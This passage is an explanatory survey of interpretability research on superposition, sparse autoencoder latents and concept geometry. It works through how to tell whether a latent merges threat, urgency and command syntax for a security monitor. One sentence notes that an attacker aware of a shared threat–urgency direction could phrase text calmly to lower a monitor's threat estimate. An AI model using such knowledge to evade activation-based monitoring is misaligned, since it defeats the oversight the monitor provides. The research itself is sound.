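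Both mechanisms can act on the same word. One of the trained networks hardly reconstructed "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but on ordinary validation passages, "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members had an R² above 0.5. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles". When those surrounding words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and the negative offset suppressed the false positive. However, the offset also shrinks the estimate for a word that appears in an unusual context.

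### Tight bottlenecks and weight decay

A tight bottleneck, where m is much smaller than the number of features, favors constructive interference over filtering. So does weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. If the signal alone has to reproduce each feature, every direction needs a length of about 1, so the squared lengths add up to roughly the number of features. If the network projects the features onto m shared dimensions, the squared lengths add up to only m. For the three concepts, the totals are 3 and 1. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, they are about 10,000 and 1,000, so weight decay strongly favors sharing.

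Prieto and colleagues first checked this on 12 artificial features with correlations arranged in a circle, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU autoencoder placed the features in a circle, as a linear one does. From six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs instead and used the ReLU to filter out their interference. With 12 dimensions, every feature had its own direction and the features no longer formed a circle.

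The Wikipedia networks followed a similar pattern. With 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clear clusters by meaning, such as verbs, proper names and sports. The science cluster contained smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions but reappeared when the researchers added weight decay. The training data had no labels for word meaning, so the clusters must come from which words appear together.

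January appears in text with February and December more often than with August, and a principal component analysis of the raw word lists arranges the months in a circle. The directions learned by a 1,000-dimensional network formed the same circle. None of the month directions were at right angles, yet a linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98. "Christmas" lay close to December, so a mention of December helped to reconstruct it. If a passage mentioned all twelve months, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancelled, which avoided a false positive for "Christmas".

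Some groups of words share directions more than others. As the researchers added dimensions, the months moved to right angles before the Roman numerals did, probably because the months occur more often. Similarly, the engineer's three concepts might be merged in a small model and separate in a larger one. A common concept such as command syntax might get its own direction at a smaller model size than a rare one.

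Words that the network reconstructed badly, with an R² below 0.3, still clustered with words of related meaning. The network had learned which words they occur with but had stored little about the words themselves. This is a reason for engineers to be cautious about clusters. A direction for urgency that lies near directions for threats may look sensible on a map of the model's concepts and still be useless for detecting urgency.

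The setting is also far simpler than a language model. A list of which words appear has no word order, so it can't show that a verb is in the imperative, which is one of the engineer's three concepts. The autoencoders learn to reconstruct their input, while a language model learns to predict what comes next. Prieto and colleagues did find clusters and a circle of months in a two-layer transformer, but they had trained it to report which words had already appeared in the passage, which is close to the autoencoders' task.

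### Similar geometry in language models

The main evidence that large language models do something similar is that the same shapes appear in them. Shape alone is weak evidence, because a circle can arise for other reasons. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to add numbers modulo 113 using uncorrelated inputs, and it arranged the numbers in circles because sines and cosines are useful for the calculation.

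Predictions from measured word statistics are better evidence. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) studies word embeddings, which give each word a fixed vector based on how often it occurs near other words. It proves that if how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them, the embeddings of the months form a closed loop, which looks like a circle in its two largest dimensions. Months in Wikipedia nearly meet this condition. The predicted shape also matched the activation vectors of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, although the proof doesn't cover such models.

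Karkada and colleagues then erased the information about which months occur near each other and recomputed the embeddings. With 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Words like "ski" and "beach" also depend on the season, and their co-occurrence with the months was enough to restore the circle. If threats and urgency behave the same way, removing every training sentence that contains both might not separate their directions, because both would still occur near many of the same words.

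Language models can also use context, which fixed word embeddings can't. The embedding of "May" is out of line with those of the other months because the word is also a verb. In Gemma 2 2B, a prompt that makes the meaning clear removes this distortion, and the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer. A mixture of concepts that comes from word statistics may therefore be strong in an early layer and weaker in a later one, so the engineer should compare layers before concluding that the model has merged the concepts.

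Broad distinctions seem to get the largest directions. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) observes that words for closely related categories occur together more often. It derives from this that the leading principal components of word embeddings should separate broad categories, such as plants and animals, before narrower ones, such as birds and fish. Nava and Wyart found this order in word embeddings and in the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score possible next tokens. By analogy, a model might have a large direction for alarming messages in general and small ones for the differences between a threat, an urgent tone and a command. Nobody has tested this for the engineer's three concepts, which don't form a hierarchy of categories.

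Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) made the most direct measurements of how close related concepts lie, in *From Stories to Features*. They had language models write roughly two million short stories illustrating 1,036 concepts and their opposites. They computed each concept's direction by subtracting the average activation vector for its opposite from the average for the concept. In Qwen3-8B, the direction for "warmth versus coldness" had a cosine of 0.94 with "empathy versus indifference" and 0.85 with "care versus harm". Its median cosine with all the other concepts was 0.16. Six shared directions accounted for 64% of the total squared length of the 1,036 vectors, and the largest roughly separated good from bad.

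These directions were very similar but not identical. Scherbakov and colleagues split the stories in half to estimate how much each direction would vary by chance, and the distance from every concept to its nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times this noise. Even at a cosine of 0.94, each direction has a component at right angles to the other that is about a third of its length, and this component can carry the difference between the concepts. The high cosines may partly reflect the stories, since a story about a warm person will usually show some empathy as well. Even so, the result suggests that the engineer should expect closely aligned directions in a large model more often than completely merged ones.

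### When a merged direction is correct

A single direction that responds to threat, urgency and command is a correct result if the model itself stores the three concepts together. When threats in the training text are usually urgent, a model with few dimensions to spare can save some by storing what the concepts have in common. Splitting the direction into "threat", "urgency" and "command" would then make the description easier to read but less accurate, because the layer doesn't represent them separately.

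Shi and colleagues make this point about SAE latents. A merged latent is an error if the SAE is supposed to recover the list of concepts that produced the text, but it may be correct if the SAE is supposed to recover the model's own representation. Good reconstruction doesn't show that the model also merges the concepts, because an SAE can reconstruct well while merging concepts that the model keeps separate. The engineer needs evidence from the model itself, such as whether its activation vectors differ between urgent threats and calm ones.

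There is also reason to doubt that a capable model would merge these concepts completely. An autoencoder loses accuracy in proportion to the variance it drops, whatever that variance represents. A language model loses accuracy only if the missing information would have helped it predict later text. A calm report of a breach probably continues with dates and figures, while an urgent warning probably continues with instructions, so the difference between them is useful for prediction even if it accounts for little variance. How useful it is compared with other information the layer could store is an empirical question.

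If the model does merge the concepts, it misrepresents text in which they don't occur together as usual. Suppose the layer holds only the shared dimension, and each concept is scored in standard deviations above its average. An account warning that scores 3 for threat, urgency and command gets the correct estimate of 3 for each. "An outsider read the payroll files in March" might score 3 for threat and 0 for the other two, and the shared dimension then gives an estimate of 1 for all three. This understates the threat and suggests urgency and a command that aren't there.

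An urgent line from a recipe, such as "Quick, take the caramel off the heat", might score 0 for threat and 3 for both urgency and command syntax, which gives an estimated threat of 2. That is twice the estimate for the stolen payroll files, so any alarm on this dimension that is sensitive enough to catch the breach will also flag the recipe. Sentences in which threat and urgency don't match may be so rare in the training text that confusing the two adds little to the model's training loss. A security monitor can't rely on that rarity, because an attacker who knows about the shared direction can write calmly to lower the estimated threat.

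## Telling a mixture from a composite concept

The engineer doesn't yet know whether the unit reads a shared direction of this kind. At least five structures would put the same account warnings at the top of its list:

| What the unit tracks | When it is active |
|---|---|
| Threats only | On any threat. The top inputs are urgent commands because threats usually come with urgency and commands |
| A weighted sum of the three concepts | On any of them, and more strongly when several are present |
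| A conjunction | Only when all three are present |
| One composite idea, such as "a demand to act against a threat" | On such demands, whatever their tone or grammar |
| Part of a concept | On some threats, say hijacked accounts, while other latents respond to the rest |

A unit that tracks only threats already works as an alarm and needs no separating, whereas a weighted sum is worth separating.

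### The factorial test on eight sentences

Natural text rarely varies threat, urgency and command independently, so the engineer has to write sentences that do. Three small changes to one sentence, each made or left out, give all eight combinations. Replacing "dusty" with "hacked" adds a threat, replacing "at some point" with "this very second" adds urgency, and replacing "will" with a comma turns the statement into a command.

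Suppose the engineer has three candidates in mind:

- threat unit: ReLU(s)
- sum unit: ReLU(s + 0.6u + 0.4c)
- all-three unit: ReLU(s + 0.6u + 0.4c − 1.6)

If s, u and c are 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, the candidates respond as follows:

| Sentence | s, u, c | Threat unit | Sum unit | All-three unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana will replace the dusty router at some point. | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
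| Ana will replace the hacked router at some point. | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ana will replace the dusty router this very second. | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Ana, replace the dusty router at some point. | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Ana will replace the hacked router this very second. | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Ana, replace the hacked router at some point. | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Ana, replace the dusty router this very second. | 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
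| Ana, replace the hacked router this very second. | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

The main effect of a concept is the average response to the four sentences that have it, minus the average response to the four that don't. The sum unit averages 1.5 on the hacked routers and 0.5 on the dusty ones, so its main effect for threat is 1.0.

An interaction measures how much the effect of one concept depends on another. To calculate the interaction between threat and urgency, the engineer subtracts a threat's effect in calm sentences from its effect in urgent ones, then averages the difference over statements and commands. In the all-three unit, a threat raises the response to an urgent command by 0.4 and doesn't change the response to any other sentence. The difference is 0.4 for commands and 0 for statements, so the interaction between threat and urgency is 0.2. The three-way interaction is the difference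 for commands minus the difference for statements, which is 0.4.

| Effect | Threat unit | Sum unit | All-three unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Urgency | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Command syntax | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Any two concepts together | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| All three together | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The sum unit and the all-three unit read the same direction with the same weights, and only the offset of −1.6 makes the all-three unit a conjunction, so it helps to record the values before the ReLU as well. At that stage, the all-three unit has main effects of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4 and no interactions, because the cutoff creates them all. If an interaction is already there before the ReLU, the activation vector can't be a plain sum of a threat term, an urgency term and a command term. An earlier part of the model must have combined the concepts, which is much better evidence for a composite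 than an interaction that appears only after the ReLU.

The all-three unit also acts as a conjunction only when the concepts are at moderate strengths. An extreme threat alone, with s = 2, produces a response of 0.4, the same as all three concepts at ordinary strength. Haider found that a neuron's activity on different concepts tends to fall into different ranges with little overlap, so the size of a response can carry information that an on-or-off test would miss. But the size won't always identify the concept. For example, the sum unit responds at exactly 1.0 both to a calm statement about a hacked router and to an urgent command about a dusty one.

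A unit for "a demand to act against a threat" would respond to both commands about the hacked router, including the calm one. If the composite concept is an urgent demand to act against a threat, the eight sentences can't distinguish it from a conjunction of the three properties, and the engineer needs two more inputs. The first, "A hacker has the payroll files. Quick, pass the salt", has all three properties, but the demand is unrelated to the hacker. The second, "You need to change that leaked password right now", is an urgent demand to act against a threat but has no imperative verb. At the end of each input, a unit for the conjunction should be active only on the first, and a unit for the composite only on the second.

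Whether such a composite counts as one concept is partly a matter of judgment, and the engineer can leave the question open. A description is useful if it correctly predicts how the unit responds to new sentences, even if English has no word for the composite.

Real responses are noisy, so every combination needs many sentences with different wording. Suppose the responses within each combination have a standard deviation of 0.5. With 20 independent sentences per combination, the estimate of the three-way interaction has a standard error of 0.5 × √(8/20), or about 0.32, and the engineer could easily miss an effect of 0.4. With 200 sentences per combination, the standard error is 0.1. Writing the sentences in matched sets of eight, like the router sentences, reduces the noise further because differences between topics cancel.

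### Why the strongest examples can't settle it

All three candidates reach their maximum on "Ana, replace the hacked router this very second." The threat unit reaches the same value on three other sentences, but threats in natural text differ in severity, and nearly all the severe ones may be urgent commands. If 90% of them are, a top-ten list for the threat unit would contain nine urgent commands on average, and about 35% of such lists would contain only urgent commands. A reader would probably dismiss a single calm example as noise.

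A convincing list of top sentences may not show that a unit is special. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied an older language model that represents a sentence with 768 numbers. They gave it about 625,000 sentences from four collections and looked at which sentences activated each neuron most. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described characters pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. Any one of these lists alone would have suggested a clear but wrong label for the neuron.

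Two annotators then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were top examples and which were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences. The patterns for neurons and for random directions each covered about seven of the ten sentences, so by this standard a random direction looks as meaningful as a neuron.

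Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the ones farthest along any direction tend to be neighbours with similar meanings. The four collections also occupy different regions, so the sentences farthest along a given direction differ between collections. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the collections. The experiment covered one small model and mainly its final layer, but any model that places similar sentences close together could produce the same illusion.

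The engineer should therefore repeat the search in several kinds of text and make the same lists for random directions as a control. Looking at the whole range of activity also helps. In the Quora questions, for example, the word "quick" became steadily rarer as the activity of neuron 275 rose. A trend like this is better evidence of a link to a word than ten sentences from one end of the range.

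SAE latents need similar controls. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions stay close to their random starting values score almost as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations, so a good score for verbal descriptions is weak evidence that training has found the model's own features.

Some tools add a statistical control but still depend on top examples. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) measures whether a neuron's top images fall into distinct clusters more clearly than a null comparison would predict. This index suits a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. The engineer's account warnings would probably form a single cluster, so a unit that sums three concepts could still get a low score.

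Automated explanations can be more useful as a source of hypotheses. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system of language-model agents that first keeps every plausible cue in an explanation of a neuron. It then splits the explanation into single conditions that an experiment could refute, and groups the related ones. For example, it would split "urgent security instruction" into urgency, security and instruction, which the engineer could use as the factors of the test.

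### Shared words and leaky rewrites

In the router sentences, the threat always comes with the word "hacked", so a unit that responds to that word regardless of meaning would look like a threat unit. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* measured how common this problem is with its own factorial test, which independently varied whether the two members of a pair had the same word and whether they had the same meaning. For "bank", one pair matches a financial bank with a riverbank, and another matches different words with the same meaning. The test covered 407 ambiguous words in nine models and compared how similarly the neurons responded to the two members of each pair.

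Sharing a word made the responses more similar than sharing a meaning did, in all nine models. In LLaMA-2-70B, the largest, the average similarity was 0.117 for pairs with the same word and different meanings, and 0.076 for pairs with different words and the same meaning. The paper summarizes the gap in a ratio:

R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both the same − both different)

A ratio above zero means the word contributes more than the meaning. In GPT-2, the ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so a unit in an early layer is more likely to respond to words. The interaction between word and meaning was below 0.04 in size in every model, so the two contributions are nearly additive.

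SAEs have the same problem. Depending on the model and layer, 18–36% of the latents active on these ambiguous words responded similarly to both meanings, and making a GPT-2 dictionary four times as wide hardly changed the proportion. One GPT-2 latent, whose automatic label describes intensifying adjectives and adverbs for sound or scale, was active on 47.5% of the inputs and did not distinguish the meanings of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "cell".

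Responses to word form don't explain most polysemanticity. When researchers corrected a standard polysemanticity score in GPT-2 for these responses, only about 10% of the neurons it had flagged as polysemantic lost that label. They consider this estimate conservative because the correction covered only the 50 clearest word detectors for each word.

The engineer can control for vocabulary by including sentences that use the word "hack" without a security threat, such as "The gardener hacked at the brambles", and sentences that describe a threat without the word, such as "A burglar copied the office key". Shell commands need the same care because "kill", "sort" and "cut" are both command names and English verbs. The test should include shell commands that contain no English imperative, and plenty of imperatives from recipes and games.

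Shared words can also make it harder to identify a composite concept. The forum post *polysemanticity is a misnomer* describes a GPT-2 XL neuron that responds to erotic stories and to cooking instructions. The post suggests pleasure as the common theme, but it also notes that the two kinds of text seemed to be linked by the word "cream". Testing the neuron on sentences about skin cream, and on pleasurable scenes that don't mention cream, would help distinguish the two explanations.

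Rewriting a sentence can change more than the intended concept. *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation* (2025) illustrates the care needed to contrast neutral sentences with polite ones. Its prompt for neutral sentences requires 8–12 blunt words with no "please", honorifics, hedging, apologies or rudeness. A separate prompt is then used to get a polite version with the same meaning.

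The router sentences are less carefully controlled. A hacked router is a reason to hurry, so "Ana, replace the hacked router at some point" may sound more urgent than the same sentence with "dusty". If "hacked" raises the perceived urgency by 0.3, a unit that tracks only urgency will show a threat effect of 0.3. The engineer can have people who don't know the hypothesis rate every sentence on all three concepts, and revise the sentences until the ratings are balanced. If some imbalance remains, the engineer can fit the unit's responses to the ratings instead of the zeros and ones.

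### A published test on emotion and formality

Emotional tone is a good place to try the test because researchers have already found units for it. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) identifies the six most selective latents for each emotion in a speech model. All six for anger were active in angry speech and inactive in matched neutral speech. But this comparison tests only one factor. Angry speech is usually loud, so the latents might track volume. The researchers would need to test them on soft angry speech and loud neutral speech to find out.

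Claflin has come closer to a full factorial test, using sentences that were formal or informal and emotional or neutral. From an SAE with 50,000 latents on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, Claflin selected latent 21607 for emotion and latent 21781 for formality because their activations differed most between sentences with and without those properties. This establishes one main effect for each latent, but not whether the emotion latent also responds to formality.

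Claflin mainly wanted to know how the two concepts combine. Claflin trained a further component on the SAE's latents to predict what the SAE had failed to reconstruct, then used a second SAE to split that component into 7,500 units. The activity of unit 4022 differed strongly between the four kinds of sentence, with a p-value of about 3 in a billion. Some strong result was to be expected, because Claflin had ranked the units by how much they varied across these conditions. But the p-value is still only about 0.00002 after multiplying it by 7,500 to allow for the search.

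Claflin then set unit 4022 to several fixed values and measured how the model's scores changed for four groups of words, including formal neutral words such as "therefore" and casual emotional words such as "totally". The effect on emotional words depended on whether they were formal, and the scores for casual emotional words moved in the opposite direction from the rest. A purely additive effect would not produce this interaction. The evidence for the interaction is much weaker, with a p-value of 0.027 from one small model. The examples that activated such units most did not help identify them, since most were words like "that" or closing brackets.

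Claflin argues from these results that overlap between concepts may be more than compression noise. This is plausible for some units, but the nonlinear terms again contributed little. In a version that trained all the components together, linear terms alone reduced the error in the model's predictions by 50.9%, and adding the nonlinear terms raised the reduction to 51.9%.

### Several latents for one concept

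The engineer's unit may also be only one piece of a concept, as with the six latents for anger. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies concepts that vary along a scale or a cycle. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activation vectors for a range of temperatures lie along a line, those for the days of the week form a circle, and those for colours form a curved surface. The researchers describe three ways an SAE can represent such a shape. In capture, a few latents are all active throughout the shape. In tiling, each latent covers its own region, for example one latent per day. In dilution, many partly redundant latents overlap.

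Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE and found mostly dilution. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to years with the same last digit, while others responded to the decade. The label of any one latent would therefore be a poor guide to how the SAE represents years.

Urgency may well be a scale too, which is a problem for a test with only two levels. A latent for moderate urgency might respond to "by Friday" but be inactive for both "at some point" and "this very second". Its main effect in the eight-sentence test would be zero even though it tracks only urgency. The engineer should include several levels of urgency and test related latents both individually and as a group.

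Groups of latents can pick out a concept that no single latent matches. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* tested this by requiring several latents to be active at once. It scored the results by F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. For photographs of tench, a kind of fish, five latents raised F1 from 0.446 to 0.768. For sentences from one-star Yelp reviews, three latents raised it only from 0.541 to 0.590. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a latent for ancient names and one for outdated words overlapped on words such as "ancient" and "fossil". Other pairs had no discernible shared meaning despite 18-fold co-activation.

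To find which latents belong together, a researcher can start with conditional co-activation, the probability that one latent is active given that another is. Suppose latents A and B are each active on 1% of tokens, and both are active on 0.6%. Then B is active on 60% of A's tokens, and A is active on 60% of B's. Suppose also that latent D is active on half of all tokens regardless of content. D is active on 50% of A's tokens, which is close to B's 60%, but A is active on only 1% of D's. Checking both directions shows that D has no special connection to A.

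Bhalla and colleagues also use pairwise couplings from the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let a_i be 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it is not. The model gives each pattern of activity a probability proportional to

exp(sum of J_ij·a_i·a_j over all pairs + sum of g_i·a_i over all latents)

The g terms account for how often each latent is active overall. The coupling J_ij measures the dependence between two latents that remains after accounting for the others. It is positive if they tend to be active together, as in capture, and negative if they tend not to be, as with latents for Monday and Tuesday might be in tiling. Strong couplings of either sign can therefore indicate latents that represent the same concept.

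As a check, Bhalla and colleagues took three latents each for colours, days and temperature, and tried to recover the groups with five measures of similarity. Conditional co-activation and the couplings worked best. Cosine similarity between latent directions and ordinary correlation between activity levels both failed. Latents that jointly represent a concept don't need similar directions, because directions must differ to span a plane. When the researchers ran the coupling-based method on a whole dictionary, they also found a group they hadn't been looking for, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts. They still call such grouping a workaround, since latents with mixed responses make the co-activation data less clear.

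Colours, days and temperatures are easier to tell apart than threats and urgency because they depend on one another much less in ordinary text. For two latents considered alone, the coupling is

J = ¼ ln(p_11·p_00 / (p_10·p_01))

where p_11 is the probability that both are active, p_00 that neither is, and p_10 and p_01 that only one is. In the invented text where 5% of sentences mention a threat, 5% sound urgent and 3% do both, these probabilities are 0.03, 0.93, 0.02 and 0.02. A perfect threat latent and a perfect urgency latent would then have a coupling of about 1.06, although each tracks its own concept. A researcher who relied on the coupling would put them in one group.

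The eight-sentence design can remove this source of error. When every combination has the same number of sentences, all four probabilities are 0.25 and the coupling between the same two latents is zero. Latents that represent parts of one concept should remain coupled if the sentences contain enough different threats and levels of urgency to activate them.

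## How sparse autoencoders merge or hide concepts

Even if a latent responds to threats, urgency and command syntax in the eight-sentence test, the model may represent the three separately. Training rewards an SAE for accurate reconstruction with few active latents, and both goals can favor a set of latents that doesn't match the model's features. These errors are easiest to see in simulations, where researchers choose the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in one such simulation.

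### Hedging: too few latents

When an SAE has fewer latents than the model has features, some features get no latent of their own. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that the SAE mixes parts of these missing features into the latents of features that correlate with them, so those latents no longer represent their own features correctly.

The smallest example has one latent and two features at right angles, each with strength 1 when present. Feature 1 occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with feature 2 on 10%. Feature 2 never occurs alone. The SAE has no bias and is tied, meaning that its encoder and decoder use the same direction d, so its reconstruction is

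ĥ = (d·h)d

The squared error is the squared length of whatever part of h lies at right angles to d. A latent equal to feature 1 is perfect when feature 1 occurs alone but misses feature 2 completely. The best latent has a cosine of 0.96 with feature 1 and 0.29 with feature 2:

| Input | Probability | Error if d is feature 1 | Error for the best d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
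| Feature 1 alone | 0.3 | 0 | 0.084 |
| Both features | 0.1 | 1 | 0.445 |
| Average | | 0.100 | 0.070 |

The mixed latent wins because the loss squares the errors. If d tilts by an angle θ from feature 1 towards feature 2, the average error is

0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)

For a small θ, the tilt adds about 0.3θ² to the error and removes about 0.2θ, so a small tilt always lowers the error. The minimum is at about 17°. When Chanin and colleagues plotted this loss, adding a sparsity penalty didn't move the minimum, because the mixed latent is active on exactly the same inputs as the pure one and is therefore no less sparse. They also swapped the two probabilities, so that the features occurred together more often than feature 1 occurred alone. The best latent was then close to an even mixture, with cosines of 0.76 and 0.65 to the two features.

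Without a bias, even independent features would mix a little, because they sometimes coincide. Most SAEs have a bias, so the researchers also trained one-latent SAEs with a bias, on data in which feature 1 was present 25% of the time. The result depended on how the features were related:

| Relationship | Feature 2 present, with / without feature 1 | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% / 20% | Feature 1 only |
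| Hierarchical | 20% / 0% | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2 |
| Positive correlation | 20% / 10% | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2, unless the sparsity penalty was high |
| Negative correlation | 10% / 20% | Feature 1 minus some of feature 2 |

A simple approximation explains the signs. Suppose the latent is active at a fixed strength whenever feature 1 is present, and the bias supplies the average of feature 2 when feature 1 is absent. The latent must then supply the difference between the two percentages, which is zero for independent features, positive in the next two cases and negative in the last.

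A high sparsity penalty helped only when the features were positively correlated. In that case, a mixed latent also fires when feature 2 occurs alone, which increases the penalty. In the hierarchical case, feature 2 never occurs alone, so there is no such increase. A negative component doesn't increase the penalty either, because it doesn't make the latent fire more often. With two latents instead of one, the SAE learned both features exactly, whether the correlation was positive or negative, so correlation caused mixing only when there were too few latents.

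In the invented text from earlier, urgency appears in 60% of threats and about 2% of other sentences. If an SAE has a latent for threats and none for urgency, the approximation gives that latent 0.58 units of urgency for every unit of threat. The latent's direction would have a cosine of 0.87 with the threat direction and 0.50 with the urgency direction, even if those two directions are at right angles in the model. An engineer would probably label the latent "security threats", but an urgent line from a recipe could also activate it.

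To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues copied trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, added 64 latents to each copy, and trained the originals and the copies on another 250 million tokens. If an old latent contained part of a missing feature, its decoder direction should lose that part once a new latent represents the feature. They measured how much the old latents' decoder directions differed between the two versions along the new latents' directions, and subtracted the same measurement for 64 random directions.

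The SAEs ranged in width from 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging decreased with width and was much stronger at widths of 4,096 and below, but no SAE reached zero. The small amount measured in the widest SAEs is harder to interpret, because activation vectors vary more along some directions than others, and both the new latents and ordinary training noise may favor those directions. A comparison with random directions would not correct for this.

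The researchers added one latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents, and the new latent came to respond to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the largest component along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", the attribute that such links use. That old latent had apparently represented the attribute together with part of its most common use.

### An L0 that is too low

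An SAE with a latent for every feature can still mix features if its limit on active latents per input is too low. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) simulated 50 features with orthogonal directions and randomly correlated activations. The data's true L0, the average number of features active per input, was 11.

An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct. With an L0 of 5, every latent was mixed, and the mean squared error was 2.73. The correct dictionary, built by hand and also limited to five active latents, had a higher error of 4.88 because it had to leave out about six active features on a typical input, whereas mixed latents can reconstruct parts of them.

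In a smaller simulation, setting L0 slightly below its true value was enough to make latents mix features. The simulation had five features and a true L0 of 2, and one of the features correlated with the other four. The researchers started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for those four features each gained a component of the feature they correlated with, but not of one another's features. When the researchers made the correlations negative, the added component became negative too.

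They also proved that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error when the limit is too low. The proof tilts one latent slightly and compares what this gains with what it costs. Suppose the latent for threats points along threat plus a small amount ε of urgency. On some inputs both concepts are present, with strengths s and u, but the limit shuts off the urgency latent. The squared error from the two concepts is then

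(u − εs)²/(1 + ε²)

As ε grows from 0, this error initially falls at a rate of 2su. On all other inputs, the tilt adds an error proportional to ε², which is negligible for small ε. A small tilt therefore reduces the average error whenever inputs of the first kind exist, and training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

The proof assumes features at right angles and a tied top-k SAE without a bias. It predicts that any features that occur together will mix, and only with a positive sign. In the training runs, negatively correlated features mixed with a negative sign and uncorrelated ones didn't mix at all. The bias in the trained SAEs is a likely reason for the difference, since it can supply each feature's average and leave the latents only the correlations to use.

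These results undermine a common way of comparing SAEs. Researchers often plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with the lowest error at each L0. In the 50-feature simulation, the trained SAEs had lower error than the correct dictionary at every L0 below 11, even at an L0 of 1, where their latents hardly resembled the features. A researcher using this comparison at those L0s would therefore reject the correct dictionary.

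If L0, the number of latents active per input, is too low at the start of training, raising it later may not fix the latents. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started with an L0 of 2 and gradually raised it to 11, many latents stayed wrong. Starting at 20 and lowering it to 11 worked.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so the researchers used an indirect sign of mixing, the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions. This average rises when many latents contain a bit of the same feature, because their directions become more alike. In the simulations, it was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few latents also worked best near 200. Most publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100.

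The value of 200 is only a rough guide, because some curves have long flat stretches. There may also be no single correct value. At an L0 of 750, some latents for Gemma 2 2B seemed to have become purer and others more mixed, which suggests the limit was too low for some and too high for others.

Finding separate latents for threat, urgency and command syntax doesn't guarantee that the engineer has separated the concepts. If L0 is too low, the threat latent may also contain some urgency, and perhaps a negative component of an unrelated topic such as baking. A report of stolen passwords at a bakery could then get a lower threat reading than the same report about a bank.

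### Absorption: a general latent with gaps

A wide SAE can have the opposite problem, a latent that doesn't respond when it should. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) traced this to pairs of features in which one implies the other. For example, every hijacked account is a security threat, but many threats don't involve an account.

Let f1 be the direction for "security threat" and f2 the direction for "hijacked account". Both features are present with probability p11, and only the threat is present with probability p10. In the correct dictionary, a general latent adds f1 for every threat and a specific latent adds f2 for hijacked accounts. Now suppose the specific latent adds f2 + δf1 instead, for some δ between 0 and 1. On a hijacked account, the general latent can drop its activity from 1 to 1 − δ, and the sum is still exact:

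(1 − δ)f1 + (f2 + δf1) = f1 + f2

The expected total activity, which the sparsity penalty charges for, is

p11(2 − δ) + p10

This falls as δ grows, while the reconstruction error stays at zero. It is lowest at δ = 1, where the general latent does not activate on hijacked accounts and the specific latent represents both features. If the SAE keeps every direction at length one, the specific latent has to activate somewhat more strongly to keep the reconstruction exact. The total on a hijacked account is then 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls from 2 to about 1.41 as δ goes from 0 to 1.

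Training produced this solution in a simulation with four features and four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE learned all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, the latent for the more general feature stopped firing on inputs that contained both. The latents for the other two features were unaffected.

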